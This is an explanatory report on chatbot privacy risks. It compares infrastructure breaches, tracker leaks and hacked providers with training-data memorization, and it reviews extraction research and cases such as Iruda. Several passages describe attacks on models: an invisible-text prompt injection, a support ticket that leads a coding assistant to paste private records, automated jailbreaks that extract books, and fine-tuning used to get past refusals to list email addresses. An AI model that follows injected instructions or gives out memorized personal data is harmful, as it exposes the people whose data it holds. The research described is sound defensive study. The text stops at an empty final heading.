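# Infrastructure breaches and model memorization as privacy risks of deployed chatbots

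## Where a chatbot keeps personal data and how it can leak

A chatbot answers written messages using a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. People use chatbots for homework and recipes, but also for matters they would hesitate to tell a friend about, such as a lump, a debt or an expired visa. According to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), the histories of these conversations have become a rich store of preferences, habits and secrets.

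A chatbot can leak personal data in two main ways. The model can reproduce text from its training data, or an outsider can reach stored conversations through an open database, a stolen password or a supplier's system. Some security companies and privacy researchers think researchers worry too much about the model and too little about the systems around it. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as the larger risk and partly on where the data is stored, which is in more places than most users would guess.

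### The path of one message

Tom, a hypothetical delivery van driver, opens a chatbot's website, types "My doctor says I have epilepsy. Do I have to tell my employer?" and attaches the letter from his clinic.

The first copy of a conversation is on the user's own laptop. The browser holds it on the page and usually keeps a login token, a string that lets the user come back without typing a password. Anyone with the unlocked laptop can read the chat, and so can a browser extension with permission to read the page. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) names popular chatbot extensions that collect a great deal of user data. Encryption hides the words on their way to the website, but an eavesdropper can still see the size and timing of the traffic and sometimes infer something from them.

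That encryption ends at the app's servers, which must decrypt the message to process it. They attach Tom's account details, the clinic letter and usually the earlier turns of the chat, and they write all of it to the conversation log, the stored record of his messages and the chatbot's answers. Staff with access to those servers can read the log. Many chatbots are wrapper apps, products that pass users' messages to another company's model and usually keep their own copy. Mireshghallah and Li point out that the developer of such an app can choose to share prompts and answers with OpenAI in return for free daily usage. Tom would typically have no way to find out whether the developer of his app had done this.

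A wrapper app may reach the model's host through a router, a service that forwards each request to one of many hosts and handles the billing. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that a router ends the encrypted session coming from the app and opens a separate one to the host, so it has the whole prompt and the whole answer in plain text while it handles the request. Routers are designed to work this way. Whether any of that text is kept afterwards depends on the policies of both the router and the host. OpenRouter, one of these services, publishes a list of what each host retains, separate from its own rules. It also tells customers that they cannot have its activity logs deleted.

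The inference provider, the company that runs the model on its own servers, also needs readable text. Some providers promise zero data retention, meaning that they don't store prompts and answers after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes this promise to eligible business customers who use its models through its API. Zero data retention leaves no stored copy to steal later, but it doesn't stop an intruder from reading requests as they arrive. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos found attackers stealing prompts from inside three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them.

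The chatbot's answer then goes back to Tom and into the log with his message. There is often more than one log. The product needs a database to show Tom his old chats, and engineers tend to keep another for finding faults, which can easily contain the same text. For example, Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) describes an unprotected server belonging to Vyro AI, which makes chatbot and image apps. The server held 116 gigabytes of logs from three apps, covering between two and seven days and including users' prompts and the login tokens to their accounts. When a log database is properly secured, company staff can still read it, as can sometimes human reviewers (Google's terms for its Gemini chatbot provide for them) and a court that orders disclosure. Copies last from days to years, depending on the company and the plan.

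Some of the conversation also goes to suppliers of analytics, advertising and customer support. Most chatbot sites generate a title for each conversation, such as "Epilepsy and driving for work", and put it in the title field of the web page. Tracking scripts on ordinary websites read that field to record which article or product a visitor is looking at. On a chatbot site, the same scripts collect a summary of Tom's medical question and send it to the suppliers.

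Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, measured how common this is. In May 2026 they typed known prompts into 42 chatbot websites and searched the outgoing traffic for those prompts and the titles the sites generated. Twenty-one sites sent the title to a tracking company, and nine sent the prompt itself, word for word. One of the prompts sent word for word was a test prompt for health sites about anxiety and trouble sleeping. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked anything, 11 also sent a tracker the user's email address, and on eight of these a single company received both the address and the conversation. Intercom, which sells customer-support software, received conversation content from two of the education sites.

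These figures come from a few sessions per site in one region of the United States, with every cookie request accepted. They can go out of date quickly, since ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers in question before the follow-up test. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), an earlier study of 20 chatbots, found analytics services on 17 and no outside companies on three.

Finally, a chat may be used to train a model. According to Mireshghallah and Li, by September 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all trained on consumer conversations unless the user opted out, and even after opting out, a user who gave an answer a thumbs-up could make the conversation available for training. If Tom's chat is used, a copy sits in the training files, where the company's researchers can read it. Traces of it may also end up in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. An administrator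 can't delete those traces like a row in a database, and if the text can be recovered, anyone who can use the model could read it.

### Memorization, infrastructure breaches and tricked models

Memorization is a model's storing of specific training text so that it can reproduce that text later. Extraction is getting the model to reproduce it. Suppose a village football club puts its coach's mobile number on its website, forty local directories copy the page, and a model trains on all of these pages. The repetition makes the model more likely to memorize the number. Years later, after the club and the directories have taken the number down, a stranger types the coach's name followed by "mobile:" and the model fills in the right digits.

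An infrastructure breach is a leak through the systems around a model, such as databases, accounts and suppliers, and does not involve the model. For example, a contractor copies the log database of Tom's chatbot to a test server and forgets to set a password. Someone scanning the internet for open databases finds it and reads about Tom's epilepsy. This leak would have happened even if the company had switched the model off a week earlier. Wiping every database the company owned, however, would not have prevented the leak of the coach's number.

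A third kind of leak needs both a running model and live data. Suppose Tom lets his chatbot read his email. An attacker sends him a message with instructions in invisible text to forward the clinic letter to an outside address, and the assistant follows them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The model has memorized nothing about Tom, and no one has broken into a server. Mireshghallah and Li describe such an attack on a coding assistant with access to a company's database. The attacker wrote instructions into a support ticket, and the assistant read private records and pasted them into the ticket.

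*GroupGPT* (2026), a paper on a group-chat assistant, divides chatbot privacy problems into two kinds, conventional data security and risks unique to language models through memorization. This third kind, the tricked assistant, would have to go under conventional data security. Mireshghallah and Li separate all three by the model's role: it is a data store in the first case, "not directly involved" in the second and an autonomous agent in the third. They add two more categories, in which someone uses a model to guess or look up facts about other people, but neither involves a leak of the chatbot's own stored data.

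Their second category is much wider than infrastructure breaches. It covers break-ins and open databases, but also court orders, confusing consent screens and conversations that users made public through a share button without realising it. A figure for one therefore cannot be used for the other. The tracking scripts are also hard to classify. They belong on the infrastructure side because the model plays no part in them, but the website's owner installed them on purpose, and most counts of breaches would leave them out.

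### Exposure, theft and harm

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study of security incidents across all industries, counts an incident as a breach only if there is "confirmed disclosure—not just potential exposure" of data to an unauthorized party. About 22,000 of the more than 31,000 incidents in the report meet this definition. People writing about chatbots rarely use terms so strictly, and a headline about a leak can refer to any of three different situations.

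Exposure means that outsiders could reach the data, whether or not anyone is known to have taken it. In January 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database containing chat history open to the internet. Wiz's researchers listed what was there and deliberately went no further, and DeepSeek closed the database after they got in touch. Their findings cannot show whether anyone else had accessed it earlier. The Vyro AI server was also exposed, and search engines that catalogue internet-connected devices had listed it for months before a researcher reported it.

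Confirming theft requires evidence that an outsider copied or used the data, and the Dragos study provides it. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the company had seeded two million prompts with canaries, unique planted secrets whose use shows that the text containing them has leaked. When someone tried to log in with a working access key that existed in only one prompt, it showed that the prompt had been read. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since the same machines were processing them. This inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than the keys.

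Demonstrated harm is rarer still. The Dragos canaries could not show any because the keys opened empty accounts. Demonstrating harm requires identifying a particular person who lost money, work or safety, and a reason to think the leak caused the loss. If Tom's employer dismisses him a month after the test server is found, the employer may have read the log or may have learned the same information from a colleague.

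The same distinctions apply to memorization. When a researcher extracts a phone number from a model, the result is roughly equivalent to finding an open database. It shows that the number can leak, but not that a stalker has extracted it.

### What "dominant" could mean

After finding the DeepSeek database, Wiz wrote that attention goes to futuristic threats while "the real dangers often come from basic risks", such as a database left open by accident. Wiz sells protection against such accidents, which is some reason to want other evidence. Mireshghallah and Li, writing as researchers, argue that memorization gets outsized attention while the most pressing harms lie elsewhere. The two sources support different halves of the claim that infrastructure breaches are the main way chatbots leak personal data and that research effort is in the wrong place. Wiz is not talking about memorization in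 particular. The harms Mireshghallah and Li have in mind include tricked assistants and automated snooping as well as breaches, and they still consider memorization a real danger in models fine-tuned (trained further) on small sets of user data.

"Dominant" is ambiguous here. It could refer to the number of incidents, but that requires defining an incident. An open database counts as one however many people's data it contains, and there is no agreed way to count a model that will output the same phone number to anyone who asks.

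Databases account for far more of the exposure when it is measured in people or records instead, though those two counts can differ widely. Mireshghallah and Li report that the February 2025 breach of OmniGPT, a wrapper app, exposed over 34 million messages and over 30,000 accounts, or about a thousand messages per account.

Chat logs can be more sensitive than training data, because much training text was already on the public web, whereas a user may tell a chatbot something he has not told his employer. But some logs contain only questions about the weather, and a memorized home address can endanger the person who lives there.

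What one would really like to compare is expected harm, which combines the other three with a quantity that nobody can read off a server:

expected harm = number of leaks × people per leak × chance that someone misuses a given person's data × damage when they do

The harm from a leak can differ greatly from what the number of records suggests, as an invented example shows. An open database exposes a million people, and one in 10,000 of them loses €500 to a fraudster, for a total of €50,000. A model outputs the home addresses of 2,000 people, and one in 100 of them has to move house because of a stalker, at €10,000 each, for a total of €200,000. The database leak exposes 500 times as many people, but the model leak does four times as much harm. Real figures may well point the other way, but estimating harm requires knowing the chance of misuse, which a record count does not include.

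No single kind of evidence supplies every term in the formula. Laboratory experiments can establish that extraction works, on which models and at what cost, but not how often anyone uses it against a stranger. Case reports supply the number of people affected and the type of data, but they favor leaks that are easy to find. Anyone can scan for open databases, while a person whose number comes out of a model will probably never hear of it. Tests of live services with canaries are the best evidence of theft, and scanning many services at once provides the denominator that case reports lack. Breach statistics show which routes attackers commonly use (outside suppliers had a part in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data), but they cover organizations in general rather than chatbots. Company policies and court filings show what a company says it keeps and what a judge has made it keep. They are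 weaker evidence of what companies actually do, and Moore found zero-retention settings that providers had ignored. Counts of research papers measure only effort, so they can support a claim that effort is misallocated only once other evidence indicates roughly how large the risks are.

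## Laboratory experiments on extracting training data from models

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or a piece of one. During training, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. For most text, the predictions improve because the model learns general patterns, such as grammar or the usual ways of ending a letter. But no general pattern predicts the digits of a football coach's mobile number, so the model can only get better at predicting them by storing them.

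Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed in *The Secret Sharer* that a model can memorize a secret even when it is much smaller than its training data. They trained a model with about 600,000 parameters, or adjustable numbers, on five megabytes of financial news plus one extra sentence containing a social security number. The model was too small to learn the articles by heart. The researchers also stopped training when it did best on text it had not seen, which ruled out the usual explanation that a model has gone over its data too many times. When they entered the sentence with the first few digits of the number, the model completed the rest.

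The researchers also tracked a planted number during training. The model assigned it a much higher probability each time it appeared in the data, then a gradually lower one while training on other text. Whether a model retains a detail therefore depends partly on how often the detail appears and how much other text comes in between.

### Planted secrets and the canary score

The planted sentence is a canary, like the ones Dragos hid in prompts, but researchers put this one in the training data to test what the model memorizes. Because they make up the secret, they know how often it appears there and can list every other secret they could have planted.

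Carlini and colleagues fix a format, such as a short phrase followed by nine digits, draw the digits at random and insert the result into the training data a chosen number of times. After training, they work out how likely each of the billion possible numbers is according to the model, and sort the list. The planted number's place in the list is its rank, and the score follows from that:

canary score = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank)

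The paper calls this score "exposure", which is confusing because it has nothing to do with the exposure of an open database.

If the secret is a four-digit PIN, there are 10,000 possibilities. If the planted PIN ranks first, its score is log₂(10,000) − log₂(1), or 13.29, which is the maximum. If it ranks 100th, the score is 13.29 − 6.64, or about 6.6. A model that had learned nothing about the PIN would on average rank it near the middle of the list, for a score of about 1. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker working down the list would need.

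A secret that ranks first among all candidates may still not appear in the model's ordinary output. In one run, the planted nine-digit number ranked first out of a billion, but it began with 2 and the most probable first digit was 0, so a casual user would have missed it. An attacker who can see the model's probabilities can search more cleverly, and the researchers extracted secrets that way, but commercial chatbots usually show only the text.

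The same paper reports a test on Smart Compose, a Google product that suggests how to finish sentences in emails. Google trained it on the emails of millions of users. A canary that occurred once among a billion sequences had no measurable effect on the model. One that occurred 10,000 times scored about 10, which made it roughly 1,000 times more likely than a random alternative but still far from extractable. By contrast, a translation model trained on only 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorized a canary that was inserted four times.

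### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Canaries show that a model can store a secret, but not how much real text an outsider could extract from a model that someone else has trained. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues studied this in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They had GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, generate hundreds of thousands of passages, and then looked for ones that were suspiciously easy for the model to predict. One check compared the model's predictions with how far ordinary compression software could shrink the same passage. This helped filter out repetitive text such as "ha ha ha ha", which is easy to predict without any memorization and also compresses well.

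Researchers selected 1,800 model outputs as possible memorized text and confirmed that 604 came from the training data. Of these, 32 contained contact details, 16 for private individuals and 16 for businesses. Some of the extracted text appeared in only one training document, though a document can repeat the same string many times.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) measured what makes extraction easier, using a test that has since become standard. The researcher takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and lets it continue with the most probable token at each step. If the next 50 tokens (about 38 words) match the original exactly, the passage counts as extractable. By this test, a model with six billion parameters had memorized at least 1% of its training data.

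The rate rose steadily with three things:

- **Repetition.** Each extra copy gives training another chance to raise the probability of the same words. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey of the field, report that memorization grows faster than the number of copies, and that models seldom memorize text with few duplicates. In one experiment they cite, a model trained on the original data produced ten times as much memorized text as one trained after the removal of duplicates.
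- **Model size.** A larger model has more room, and it also memorizes faster. The relationship in the 2023 study was roughly logarithmic, so that each tenfold increase in size added a similar amount to the rate.
- **Prompt length.** A longer opening leaves less doubt about which passage should follow. Millions of phone numbers come after the word "mobile", but few come after the coach's name, the name of the club and the heading of its contact page. In a test set weighted towards repeated passages, the six-billion-parameter model completed 33% after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

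The standard test doesn't work well on a chatbot, because it has been trained to answer people and tends not to continue a piece of text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues overcame this with a kind of input that made ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, stop conversing and start producing raw text unrelated to the input. According to Xiong and colleagues, the attack produced training text up to 150 times as often as ordinary queries.

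OpenAI had not published its training data, so Nasr and colleagues built a large collection of web text and counted an output as training data only if at least 50 tokens in a row exactly matched text in the collection. They recovered more than 10,000 different passages and spent about $200 on queries. They also searched a sample of outputs for personal details such as phone numbers and email addresses, and found real ones in 16.9% of the sample.

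That last figure is the share of outputs under attack, and doesn't measure how often an ordinary ChatGPT user would have seen a stranger's phone number. The attackers also couldn't choose whose details came out. The study is very good evidence that a widely used chatbot had memorized personal data and that its safety training had only hidden it, but much weaker evidence that somebody looking for one particular person would have succeeded.

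### Telling memorization from a good guess

A capable model can sometimes complete a sentence correctly even if the sentence was not in its training data. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much this inflates the results of extraction experiments. They used OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data with 5,000 from entries written after training ended.

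When the model had to produce only ten tokens, it got 7.54% of the training passages right. It also got 1.84% of comparable passages that it could not have memorized, so guessing accounts for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. When it had to produce 50 tokens, it got 0.74% of the training passages right and almost none of the others.

Most personal details are short, so a model can sometimes produce them correctly without having memorized them. If a model produces an employee's email address, and every address at the company has the form firstname.lastname, it may have generated the address from the person's name and that pattern. A correct ten-digit mobile number is much harder to explain that way. In both cases, a fair test of memorization compares the result with similar details of people who were not in the training data.

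Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues also propose a stricter definition of extractable text. The model must be more likely to produce the passage than good guessing can explain, and almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts. The second condition matters because a model can memorize far more text than an attacker could extract. In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, they found evidence that 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* was memorized, but only 12.3% would come out word for word within 100,000 queries. Extracting some of the rest would take longer than the age of the universe at a thousand queries a second.

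### Whole books from open and commercial models

Most of the large extraction experiments since 2025 have used books, mainly because of copyright lawsuits. Books also suit these experiments because researchers can check a model's output against the full text.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download for memorized text from 200 books. At every tenth character of each book, they calculated the probability that the model would complete the next 50 tokens exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

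On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of the passages in Books3, the collection of pirated books from which the 200 came, but the share varied enormously between books. The model had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. With a threshold of 1%, it could reproduce 91% of the first Harry Potter book in pieces, but less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) gives earlier estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. An author or a patient cannot tell from overall figures like these whether a model has memorized their text.

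The researchers checked that they were not counting lucky guesses. Phi 4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, completed only famous quotations from the one book they tested closely. For books published after Llama's training, the only passages above the threshold were copyright notices and popular quotes.

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because outsiders cannot see the models' probabilities and the companies add filters. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on 13 books in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and then kept asking it to continue, without supplying any more of the text. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers used an automated jailbreak on those two, a method that keeps varying a request until the model complies. The results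 below are from the best runs on the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The settings differed from model to model, so the table is not a ranking. It also shows a case favorable to extraction. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and they recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, which none of the models could have seen. However, the low figure for GPT-4.1 partly reflects a refusal at the end of the first chapter. A refusal doesn't remove memorized text from the weights, and starting from other chapters could extract different text.

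All four models are now old. Ahmed and colleagues noticed in late November 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's app, but their method still worked on some of the systems when they checked in December. The experiment is best read as a test of safeguards. It shows that someone can extract a large amount of memorized text for a few dollars despite refusals and filters.

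### How much a model can store

Several groups have tried to measure how much a model can memorize. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can get better at predicting them only by memorizing them. The researchers increased the amount of data until the total memorized stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer).

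Other methods give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, from training models on made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach using random labels and arrived at about 0.8 bits. The figure evidently depends on the model and the kind of data, and its first decimal place is unreliable.

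Even by the highest estimate, a model can store only a small fraction of its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with eight billion parameters whose developers trained it on about seven terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits each, its parameters could hold 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly a two-thousandth of that. Compression would let the model store somewhat more, but still not most of the text. Morris and colleagues also predict that, for most modern models, nobody could reliably tell whether an average passage had been in the training data.

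None of this protects a particular person. Ten random digits contain about 33 bits of information, so at 3.6 bits per parameter the coach's number would take up about nine parameters, plus whatever the model needs to link it to his name. At 0.8 bits per parameter, the number would take up about 42 of the model's eight billion parameters. Limited capacity reduces the share of training data that can leak, but it doesn't determine which part leaks.

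### Fine-tuning on emails and chats

Companies fine-tune a model to make it better at a particular job. A hospital might fine-tune one on its letters, or a chatbot company on its conversation logs. Some direct evidence supports Mireshghallah and Li's concern about fine-tuning on private data.

In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned models on six kinds of text, with each run making one pass over a million 128-token sequences. They then ran the standard test, prompting the model with 50 tokens from a sequence and checking whether it reproduced the next 50. They excluded anything the model could reproduce before fine-tuning. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the memorization rate was 0.015% on general web pages, 0.05% on old books, 0.3% on mathematics and 2.6% on computer code. It was 4.1% on WildChat, a public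 collection of conversations with chatbots, and 4.6% on emails from the energy company Enron.

The two kinds of text most likely to contain personal matters had rates around 300 times the rate for web pages. Larger models memorized more. Among five models from one family, ranging from half a billion to 14 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size multiplied the rate for chats by about 2.5.

Borkar and colleagues counted memorized passages of any content, so their figure of one conversation in 24 does not measure how often secrets leak. A good part of that 4% is probably boilerplate. Emails are full of disclaimers, headers and forwarded text, and chats also contain a lot of repeated material. The short phrases in a memorized chat passage typically appeared thousands of times elsewhere in the data, compared with roughly a hundred times for those in most similar passages that the model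 had not memorized. Borkar and colleagues conclude that duplicated and templated text largely drives the high rates. Some boilerplate is still personal, such as a phone number in an email signature that appears in the data 500 times because its owner sent 500 work emails.

Memorization was also hardest to predict for chats. The same researchers built a program that predicts, before fine-tuning starts, which passages a model will memorize. The 1% of web passages that the program flagged as riskiest included about 95% of those the model went on to memorize, compared with 7% for chats.

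Less research has focused on personal details themselves. In 2018, Carlini and colleagues extracted credit card numbers from a model trained on the Enron emails. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on financial documents in seven languages at once, and found that the share of personal details an attacker could extract differed clearly between languages. Larger models leaked more personal details even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the number further in models with fewer than four billion parameters, but not consistently in those with eight to 12 billion. A company therefore can't assume that a result for one model or language will hold for another.

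Canaries help explain why results vary so much. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model to sort bank customers' questions by topic. Sixty-four canaries each paired a made-up customer's name with a four-digit reference, which the model had to include in its answer. In one version of the experiment, the customer's message also contained the reference. In the other, the researchers blanked it out, so the model could only produce it from memory. They then tested both versions with the reference hidden.

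When the message contained the reference, the canary score stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances. The model had learned to copy the number and had hardly stored it. When the reference was blanked out, the typical score reached the maximum of 13.29 by 16 appearances. The same distinction applies to real data. A model is much more likely to memorize an order number from a support reply if the number came from the company's records than if the reply repeated it from the customer's own message.

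Other choices mattered almost as much, so there is no fixed number of repetitions below which a detail is safe. Canaries that appeared four times had a typical score of 3.4 when all the canaries appeared four times, but reached the maximum when some of the others appeared more often. Canaries placed late in training scored higher than early ones if the size of the training adjustments stayed constant, and lower if it shrank towards the end. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that a low extraction risk in one test is not enough to show a low risk in another.

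### From famous books to private people

The results for books don't transfer directly to people. Fans, reviewers and pirates have copied passages of Harry Potter all over the web, so the same paragraph may appear thousands of times in a model's training data. The coach's number was on about forty pages. If Tom's chatbot is trained on his conversation, the training data may mention his epilepsy only once. The experiment closest to his case is the Smart Compose test, where a single mention among a billion sequences left no trace. That is only moderately reassuring, because larger models memorize more, and Smart Compose had millions of parameters while current models have billions or more.

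An attacker also has less information than a researcher trying to extract a book, who knows how the book begins and can compare every line of the output with the original. Someone looking for Tom's diagnosis might have only his name, and a model that hasn't memorized it can easily generate a false one. Nasr and colleagues could tell real phone numbers from invented ones by checking them against a copy of much of the web, so the details they confirmed had already been public, at least for a time. Partly because of such arguments, some researchers consider memorization overstudied.

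Fine-tuning on private records removes several of these obstacles. The data set is small, so each record has more influence on the model. The text is not available elsewhere, so an attacker who extracts it learns something new. The people who can query the model may also know the records' format. For example, a clinic's letters to employers might all open with a name, a date of birth and then a diagnosis. A receptionist who has seen a few of them could type the opening with Tom's name and let the model continue.

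Models memorize the fixed wording of such letters most readily. It is less certain that they also memorize the diagnosis, but a diagnosis resembles the blanked-out reference number in the OpenAI experiment, since the opening doesn't reveal it and the model can only get it right by storing it. A patient with a long illness may have a dozen letters on file. In the OpenAI experiment, the typical canary reached the top of the list after 16 appearances, and in a second experiment, with a model that reads screenshots, it took only four. Carlini and colleagues found that only differential privacy, a training method that uses random noise to limit the influence of any one record, removed the effect completely, and it made the model somewhat less accurate.

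## Reported memorization leaks from chatbots in public use

Nasr and colleagues extracted real phone numbers from ChatGPT, but they had to attack it. There are few reports of chatbots giving a stranger's details to ordinary users, and in most of them the details may well have come from somewhere other than the model's weights. There may be no fully documented case in which a member of the public, without trying to, received a private person's data that a model had memorized. The closest well-known example is the South Korean chatbot Iruda, but the details it disclosed probably came from a database.

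### Iruda and the borrowed replies

Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, ran two apps called Text At and Science of Love. Users of Science of Love uploaded their conversations from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app, and paid for an estimate of how much affection the other person felt for them. In December 2020 the company launched Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger. Iruda had more than 750,000 users within a month.

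Scatter Lab had built Iruda from the uploaded conversations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, South Korea's privacy regulator found that the company had trained its model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users. The company had not deleted or encrypted the names, mobile numbers and addresses in them.

Users of Science of Love, who began preparing a lawsuit in January 2021, said the chatbot Iruda had produced real names and detailed addresses (Bu, *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues (Comprehensive)*). Some also said that when they typed an ex-partner's pet name, Iruda answered in a tone similar to the ex-partner's. The company replied that it had removed names, addresses and all digits from the data. It suspended Iruda on January 12, amid a separate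 outcry over the chatbot's abusive remarks about minorities. In an interview for *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (Chea, 2021), the company's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, later disputed 19 of the roughly 20 controversial screenshots.

Whether this counts as memorization depends on how Iruda produced its answers. Scatter Lab had trained a model and also put about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties into a reply database. In *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, a lawyer's commentary on the decision, Park (2021) explains that Iruda answered by selecting one of these stored sentences. Suppose a woman had written to her boyfriend, "I'm at Minji's, the blue door behind the bakery." If a stranger asked Iruda, "Where are you?", the program could send that line word for word.

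The model chose each reply from a table of stored messages, so the names and addresses that users reported were probably copied from that table rather than memorized by the model. Deleting a message's row would have stopped it from leaking. This wasn't an infrastructure breach in the usual sense either, because the product was designed to send the stored messages to strangers, and nobody had to break into the database or find it unsecured.

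Kim told Chea that Scatter Lab was training the next version to produce only sentences that were not in the database. That would stop the chatbot from copying stored replies, but a model that writes its own sentences can still reproduce training text. Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* reports that Scatter Lab had earlier said the model posed no risk of leaking personal information because it stored data as vectors, or lists of numbers. But Carlini and colleagues extracted people's contact details from GPT-2, which also consists of numbers.

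On April 28, 2021, the regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $92,900, for eight violations. It decided that mentioning "new service development" in the apps' terms did not amount to consent, since nobody could have guessed from those words that a chatbot would reuse their love messages. According to Park, the regulator also objected that the company used the reply database without pseudonymizing the messages, which means replacing the details that identify people. Other violations had little to do with the chatbot's answers. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* lists a failure to destroy the data of people who had closed their accounts and the use of information about users' sex lives without separate consent.

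These findings make the users' claims more believable because they contradict the company's account of how carefully it had cleaned the data. They do not confirm that Iruda revealed any particular person's address.

The best-documented leak in the affair came from a project Scatter Lab had on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, rather than from the chatbot. From October 2019 to January 2021, the project included 1,431 KakaoTalk messages alongside the company's AI models. The messages contained 22 first names and 34 place names, which according to Park were districts and neighborhoods. They also showed people's gender and whether they were friends or lovers. An acquaintance might well recognize someone from a first name, a neighborhood and a relationship.

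In *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*, the company told Cho that the messages were samples for internal testing and that its automatic filter had missed some of the names. This was an ordinary infrastructure leak that began 14 months before Iruda's launch, and anyone who found the page could read the messages without using a chatbot.

The users' lawsuit took more than four years to reach a judgment. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that on June 12, 2025, a Seoul court awarded them up to 400,000 won (a little under $300) each in damages. The court found that Scatter Lab had not obtained meaningful consent, and it rejected its arguments that the data was sufficiently pseudonymized and that the training was scientific research. Scatter Lab has appealed.

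### Email addresses and access keys

The evidence for memorization is better in a few cases where researchers deliberately tested products that companies were already selling.

In November 2023, a *New York Times* journalist received an email from a stranger, Rui Zhu, a doctoral candidate at Indiana University Bloomington. Zhu said the address came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to *How strangers got my email from ChatGPT* (2024), the journalist's account as reprinted in the Oman Observer, Zhu's team had obtained business and personal email addresses for more than 30 of the newspaper's employees.

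The chatbot had been trained to refuse requests to list people's addresses. The researchers got around this with the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sells to customers. They gave the service a short list of employees' names with their correct addresses, and the fine-tuned model then supplied addresses for other employees. The list did not need to include the journalist's address, because it only had to teach the model to answer a name with an address.

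According to Business Today (2023), the model gave the correct work email address for 80% of the employees tested. But many addresses at the newspaper consist of a first name, a dot and a last name, and the researchers' examples would have shown the model this pattern, so many of the correct answers may have been guesses. The 80% figure does not include personal addresses, which are more worrying because they don't follow a company format.

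Access keys are much harder to guess. Programmers sometimes write a password or key directly into their code, then publish the code on GitHub, where AI companies collect it to train coding assistants. In *Do Not Give Away My Secrets* (2023), Huang, Li and colleagues removed the credentials from 900 pieces of public code and asked coding assistants to fill the gaps. GitHub Copilot produced 2,702 strings in the right format for a credential.

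The model probably made up most of these strings. The researchers could match fewer than one in ten to text on GitHub. They tested only a limited set of keys they considered harmless to test, and two worked, so at least two of the strings were real keys. This is strong evidence of memorization, because a model has practically no chance of producing a long random key that opens a real account unless it has seen the key.

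*CodexLeaks* (2023), by Niu, Mirza and colleagues, looked for personal information in the output of the model behind Copilot. About 8% of the prompts led to a privacy leak. The leaked details often belonged to someone closely connected in the training data to the person in the prompt, so an attacker looking for one person could get a colleague's details.

In both studies, the researchers designed prompts to extract secrets, and much of what they found had already been public on GitHub. A programmer can also cancel a leaked key and issue a new one, which isn't possible with a home address.

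### Wrong numbers and home addresses

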